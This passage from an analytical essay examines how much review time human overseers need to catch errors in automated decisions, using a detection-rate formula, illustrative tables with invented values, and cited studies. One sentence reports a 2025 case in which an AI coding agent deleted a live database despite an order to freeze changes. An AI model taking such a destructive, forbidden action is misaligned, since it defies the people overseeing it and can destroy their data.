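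A minimum review time in minutes makes a breach much easier to prove, because the inspector needs only the daily total of files. If the law required ten minutes for each benefits file, a clerk working 480 minutes could spend that long on at most 48 files. If the clerk signed 60, at least 12 of them broke the rule. Cigna's practice would have broken even a one-minute minimum. The doctor who refused 121,000 claims in two months could have spent a full minute on only 19,200 of them in 40 eight-hour days, so at least 101,800 refusals would have been too fast.

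The weakness of a minimum is that it is the same for simple and difficult cases. Suppose a clerk has 40 simple renewals that need three minutes each and ten difficult claims that need 36, which fills the day exactly. An eight-minute minimum would force the clerk to spend 320 minutes on the renewals, leaving 16 minutes for each difficult claim. The office would comply with the law even though the difficult claims got less than half the time they need. A rule based on the average across the day, like the laboratory rule, avoids this problem, but a clerk could meet it and still rush the difficult claims.

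A minimum review time may also become the normal amount, and an office with no other standard to follow might shorten reviews that now take longer. The laboratory rules address this risk by stating that 100 slides is an absolute maximum and not a performance target. Laboratories must also set a limit for each technician based on their performance and reassess it at least every six months.

Time records are also better evidence of a breach than of compliance. If a file was open for eight seconds, nobody read it, but a file that was open for twenty minutes may only have been left open on the clerk's screen. Forcing people to wait can help somewhat, but participants in the first student experiment by Rastogi and colleagues still accepted a third of the planted errors when they had to spend 25 seconds on each case.

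A low time threshold might work better as a trigger for an investigation than as a definition of enough time. If reviewers averaged less than a minute on decisions that depend on a written file, the organisation would have to show how they could have checked the decisions in that time. It would need evidence such as timed trials, notes on what reviewers looked at and the results of tests with planted errors. The UK may not need a new statute to try this, because the 2025 Act lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. An office whose reviewers took longer would not automatically pass, and inspectors could still test whether they catch mistakes.

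## How to define enough time for different kinds of task

A usable definition of enough time has to specify different amounts of time for reviewing a photograph and reviewing a disability claim. An office also has to be able to check whether its reviewers get that much time.

Wagner lists seven signs that the person in an automated process is only a formality. The person has little time relative to the task, lacks qualifications for it, carries heavy legal liability if it goes wrong, gets little support with demanding or disturbing work, has to adapt to the system, lacks relevant information, or lacks the authority to change decisions and rarely does so. Wagner puts time first and treats it as a matter of degree. The less time the person has, the more likely it is that the process is effectively automated. This test can compare two offices that do the same work, but it can't show whether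 either allows enough time. *Humans in the loop* (Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, 2025) still lists how much time is enough among the questions that designers have to answer.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the question, even when the material is the same. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of a program that labels a photograph as a person driving. A reviewer can confirm that label quickly, but needs longer to judge whether the photograph shows an offence, because they may have to work out what the driver is holding and whether the law makes an exception.

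*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a rule for AI systems that write, defend and test software. The time available for a decision must exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. If it doesn't, the system should act within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, or not act at all. For example, it might block a suspicious internet address for a fixed period. Safety engineers in nuclear plants similarly compare the time available with the time needed. Applying the rule also requires deciding how good the reviewer's check has to be, because that determines how long it takes.

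### A condition that an office can test

For a given type of task, let *D*(*t*) be the error detection rate when reviewers have time *t*. The required time is the shortest *t* at which *D*(*t*) reaches the office's chosen target. The office meets the time condition if its reviewers have at least that long.

A simple curve for the detection rate is

*D*(*t*) = *M*(1 − exp(−(*t* − *s*)/*r*)),

with *D*(*t*) = 0 until *t* exceeds *s*. Here *s* is the reading time, before which the reviewer can't catch anything. The ceiling *M* is the share of errors that the reviewer would catch with unlimited time. The pace *r* is how long the reviewer takes, after the initial reading, to catch 63% of the errors they will ever catch. A larger *r* therefore means slower progress. For a target *q*, the required time is

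*t* = *s* + *r* · ln(*M*/(*M* − *q*)).

The table uses a ceiling of 95% and invented values for *s* and *r*.

| Task | *s* | *r* | Time to catch 50% | Time to catch 80% | Time to catch 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image check: does the photo show a driver? | 1 second | 2 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 4.7 seconds | 6.9 seconds |
| Rule check: is the income below the limit? | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 50 seconds | 94 seconds | 138 seconds |
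| Case judgement: is the applicant fit for work? | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 12.2 minutes | 17.7 minutes |

If the target is 80%, a single 94-second minimum for all three tasks would be twenty times as long as the image check needs, but it would end before the person judging the case had finished reading. For each task, raising the target from 80% to 90% adds as much time as raising it from 50% to 80%.

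If the ceiling is only 75%, no amount of time is enough to catch 80% of errors. The ceiling can be this low because the file lacks the document that would reveal the mistake, or because the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. The office then has to improve the file or the training before it is worth adding time.

The target depends on how many faulty decisions the office can accept. If the program is wrong in 5% of cases and the office can accept faulty decisions in 1%, reviewers have to catch 80% of the errors. If a better program is wrong in only 2%, they have to catch half, and the case judgement takes 6.7 minutes instead of 12.2. The shorter time is enough only if the better program's errors are as easy to find as the old ones, which they may not be.

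The condition also needs a limit on how many correct proposals reviewers overturn. Otherwise a reviewer could reach a detection rate of 100% almost immediately by rejecting every proposal.

### Measuring the curve

*The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes this tradeoff in insects, rodents and primates. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* gives the equation that psychologists generally use for it, whose curve has the same shape as *D*(*t*). That curve shows sensitivity, or how well people tell two kinds of case apart, instead of the detection rate. An office could use sensitivity too, because people can't raise it just by rejecting more proposals.

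The tester has to set the time to measure the curve. Reviewers who choose their own pace probably spend longest on the hardest files, so long reviews could be less accurate than short ones even if extra time helps. *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions* describes a common solution, in which people can answer only during a brief signal, such as a beep, and the researcher varies the signal's timing. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* used six time limits between 0.7 and 4.2 seconds, with 60 trials per person at each, and fitted a curve to each person's results.

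In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance*, researchers fitted such a curve for each person on each of several memory tasks, then used it to decide how long to show that person the material. An office could set its caseload in a similar way.

In an office trial, each file would close at the time limit, and the reviewer would have to accept or reject the proposal by then. The office would use files with seeded errors to measure the detection rate, and sound files to measure how often reviewers overturn good proposals. With 100 seeded errors at each time limit, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Testing six time limits would take 600 seeded errors, or 2,400 files if one file in four contained an error. The trial would take a little over three hours for image checks averaging five seconds each. For case judgements averaging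 12 minutes each, it would take 480 hours, or six working days for each of ten reviewers. The office would have to repeat the trial only when the program or the work changed.

Airports already test screeners during normal work. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which adds fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they caught or missed them. This measures how many threats screeners catch at their usual pace. To learn how many more they would catch with more time, an airport would also have to vary how long they have.

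To check whether seeded errors are easier to catch than the program's own, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the program's errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently seeded errors that they miss. If reviewers miss 20% of seeded errors and the ratio is 2, they miss 40% of the program's errors. They therefore catch 60% of the program's errors, not the 80% measured with seeded errors. To calculate the ratio, the office needs experts to recheck a sample of real decisions slowly enough to find the errors that reviewers missed.

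### What changes the required time

More evidence takes longer to check, and even evidence of the same general kind, such as images, can need very different amounts of time. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI* cites average reading times of 35 and 76 seconds for mammograms in Britain's breast screening programme, and 2.81 minutes for tomosynthesis, a layered version of the same examination. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* reports that four radiologists working independently in a British lung cancer screening trial averaged between 7.0 and 12.4 minutes per case. An office that set one required time for all image checks would be wrong about most of these. These are also the times people took, which may be more or less than they needed.

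Each extra document adds to the reading time in the formula. Two bank statements that take a minute each to read would raise the time for the case judgement from 12.2 minutes to 14.2.

Novelty is more likely to slow the pace, because the reviewer has to work out what a mistake would look like. If *r* doubles from five minutes to ten, the required time rises to 21.5 minutes. The EDPS says a welfare system should pass a case to a person when it is unusual, for example when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. The office could treat these cases as a separate type of task and allow more time for them.

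Whether a decision can be undone affects the target. Ghanem considers this the most important factor in deciding how much a system may do alone, and describes a 2025 case in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an order to freeze changes. The data could be restored from a backup. Where errors are that easy to reverse, catching half of them in advance may be enough. Benefits decisions are harder to reverse, because an office can repay money it wrongly withheld but can't undo an eviction that happened in the meantime.

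Competent reviewers also differ in speed. The four radiologists averaged about 9.1 minutes, so a limit set at that average would leave the slowest more than three minutes short of their usual time. When they read alongside a trained radiographer, the slowest radiologist saved 3.8 minutes per case and the fastest saved 0.1. An office therefore can't assume that a new aid will shorten everyone's checks equally.

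Reviewers can also get worse during a session, whatever their pace. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, Fysh and Bindemann (2017) asked 80 students to compare 200 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed two different people. The students worked through five blocks with average time targets of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 seconds per pair, in that order or the reverse. They caught 58% of the mismatches when the target was two seconds. Averaged over both orders, the share they caught also fell from 74% in the first block to 53% in the last. They recognised more of the true matches as the session went on, so they had mostly become more willing to answer "same person". Earlier studies found a similar decline even when people took regular breaks. An office that tests its reviewers only in the morning may therefore set a required time that is too short for the afternoon.

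Some evidence doesn't exist when the review begins. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) gives the example of a post that reads "You bastard! I'm gonna kill you!!" Later posts might reveal that the recipient was a friend whom the sender had lured to a surprise party. A moderator who studied the first post for an hour would learn nothing about the party. Susser contrasts decisions like this with checking whether a driver broke the speed limit, which depends on a single moment.

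The office therefore needs to plan for waiting time as well as working time. If an employer takes five days to confirm an applicant's wages, the reviewer can work on other files in the meantime, but should not decide the claim early just because they have finished reading it. Waiting is risky with a threatening post because the threat might be real, so a platform could hide the post temporarily and decide later whether to remove it.

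### Objections to requiring a minimum time

*The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching* describes quick, effortless accuracy as a hallmark of expertise, although fingerprint examiners say their work depends on careful analysis. Research on faces supports both views. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) tested seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. The super-recognisers did far better than students after seeing a pair of faces for two seconds. Trained forensic examiners, whose results came from an earlier study, did no better than students at two seconds but outperformed them at 30 seconds.

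Towler and colleagues also compared larger groups on an international test with 20 pairs of faces. The super-recognisers reported taking 1.1 hours on average and the examiners 8.7 hours, or about 3 minutes per pair compared with 26. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, in the statistical sense, but the super-recognisers sometimes declared with high confidence that two different people were the same person, which the examiners never did. In a criminal investigation, such a mistake could help convict an innocent person.

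A legal minimum of 30 seconds would waste some super-recognisers' time, and a limit of two seconds would remove the examiners' advantage over students. This is a good argument against setting one number for everyone, but not against the time condition, because a group that reaches the target in two seconds has a required time of two seconds. The office has to test that group instead of assuming that experienced people are fast enough. Fysh and Bindemann note that passport officers have performed no better than students at matching faces.

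Another objection is that average times hide rushed cases. Suppose an office averages 12 minutes on the case judgement in the table. If every case gets 12 minutes, reviewers catch 79% of the errors. If half get four minutes and half get 20, they catch only 55%, assuming the cases are equally difficult and equally likely to contain errors. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, but nearly half of the reviews could be far too short without changing the median.

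Spending more time on some cases than others is often sensible, though. Fysh and Bindemann let people spend longer on difficult pairs and catch up on easy ones. An office can keep that flexibility by sorting cases into types and recording how many of each type got less than the required time. It can also plant errors among the shortest reviews to check whether those cases really were easy.

Reviewers can leave a file open while they do something else, so the condition should limit the caseload the office assigns rather than require each reviewer to keep a file open for twelve minutes. A reviewer who finishes a proper review in eight minutes can move on. Ghanem suggests detecting idling by comparing how often a reviewer overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. If a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer overrides none of the decisions, that reviewer has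 missed all 50 errors, however long the files were open.

Wagner's seventh sign, rare disagreement, needs the same comparison. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed a program's assessments of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases. Without the program's error rate, that figure is as hard to interpret as the one from Poland's job centres.

A rule about review time is useful even if an office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch. The office has to decide how many people to hire before it has those results, and a required time lets it calculate the number. It can also compare the caseload with the required time every day, whereas it needs weeks of seeded errors to notice that detection has fallen. Using both measures helps the office find out why reviewers miss errors. If they have enough time but still miss most errors, the problem is probably their training, information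 or authority.

A more serious objection is that delay harms people too. Susser points out that the US Constitution guarantees a speedy trial, even though a longer one might uncover more evidence.

The curve can show how much extra review time it takes to catch one more error. For the case judgement, increasing the time per file from 12.2 to 13.2 minutes raises the detection rate by about 2.7 percentage points. If 5% of files contain errors, reviewers would have to spend that extra minute on about 735 files, or more than 12 hours in total, to catch one more error. If they already spent 17.7 minutes per file, catching one more would take nearly 37 extra hours. That may be worthwhile if the error would send someone to prison, but not if it would delay a small refund.

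Hurrying can also just move the work elsewhere. Susser describes social media companies that automated moderation to save time, then had to build slow appeal processes because of the mistakes. Some people's cases also get more time than others'. Facebook had better-trained staff do an extra review of politicians' and celebrities' posts before removing them, but could remove ordinary users' posts without this extra step. An office that justifies quick reviews by the harm of delay should be able to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to people whose reviews are slow.

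### What time cannot replace

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions, and intend to do the job properly.

A shortage of time mainly affects the first two. A person might see a warning too late to understand it, or the override button might work for only a fraction of a second. However, Sterz and colleagues also describe a worker who hits the stop button just before a factory robot would have injured somebody. They count this as effective oversight because a split second was enough to see the danger and prevent it.

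Someone with unlimited time can still fail any of the four conditions. A person watching a fleet of driverless vehicles may be unable to stay attentive because nothing happens. A recruiter who has to correct unfair rankings may also have orders to interview only the top candidates, which gives them a reason to leave the rankings alone. A reviewer who must file a report after every override may, like the Polish counsellors, have a reason to let a doubtful decision through.

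These failures all lower the ceiling in the formula, provided that the office counts the errors reviewers correct and not those they only notice. If a supervisor reverses every override, the ceiling is zero. An office that counted noticed errors could still report a high detection rate in that case, even though every faulty decision went out unchanged.

### When reviewers cannot have enough time

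Suppose an office has 200 case judgements a day, of which the program gets ten wrong. Four reviewers, each with seven hours a day for reviewing, can spend 8.4 minutes on each case. On the invented curve, they would catch 63% of the errors, short of the 80% target.

| Arrangement | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|
| Four reviewers check all 200 cases for 8.4 minutes each | 63% |
| Four reviewers check 137 random cases for 12.2 minutes each | 55% |
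| Four reviewers check 137 cases containing nine of the ten errors for 12.2 minutes each | 72% |
| Six reviewers check all 200 cases for 12.2 minutes each | 80% |
| No routine review, but four in ten people with a wrong decision appeal | 38% |

If the office chose cases at random, it would catch fewer errors than if it reviewed every case in a hurry. It would catch more only if the 137 cases contained more than about 78% of the errors, so it needs a good way to choose them. Sterz and colleagues describe one method, in which a program gives a set of possible answers that has a known chance of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. The office must also decide what happens to the other 63 cases. If they wait, the backlog grows by more than 1,200 cases in 20 working days.

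Hiring two more reviewers would meet the target but add two salaries. The six reviewers would be busy about 97% of the time, so an uneven flow of cases would soon produce long queues. A seventh would reduce that share to 83%. The calculation assumes that new reviewers work as well as experienced ones, but they may take months to reach that level.

The office could stop reviewing every case and openly call the decisions automated. Applicants would then know that no person had considered their case, and the four reviewers could spend 40 minutes on each of 42 appeals a day. Wagner argues that the rules for full automation should apply anyway when the person barely has time to decide, and the EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

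But being open about automation doesn't make the decisions more accurate. In this example, about two-thirds of the people with a wrong decision would have to appeal for the office to catch as many errors as it did with hurried reviews, and people are unlikely to appeal against a payment they should not have received. The office could check a random sample of the remaining decisions, but the EDPS warns that this finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect. Open automation therefore suits decisions where the people affected can easily recognise a mistake and the office can fully correct it.

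Ghanem's preset limits are a compromise between full automation and reviewing every case. For example, the office could let the program renew unchanged claims but require a person to approve any cut or refusal. Ghanem predicts that when there are many cases, setting limits and checking a sample afterwards catches more errors than asking people to approve every action. No experiment has yet tested that prediction. Checking a sample afterwards also catches errors in time only if the office can still reverse them.

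If none of these arrangements reaches the target and a mistake would do severe, permanent harm, the office should not use the system for that decision. Relying on busy professionals to catch the mistakes is a poor alternative. According to the EDPS, the providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to notice unsafe cancer treatment recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

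If the office rejects the program, people will have to decide the cases without it. Suppose they would get 20 of the 200 cases wrong. With the program and a hurried review, about four of the program's ten errors would remain, along with any good proposals that the reviewers overturned. If the reviewers overturned fewer than 16, applicants would be better off with the program, even though the review missed its target. The office needs to measure how many mistakes its staff make without the program before deciding whether to reject it.
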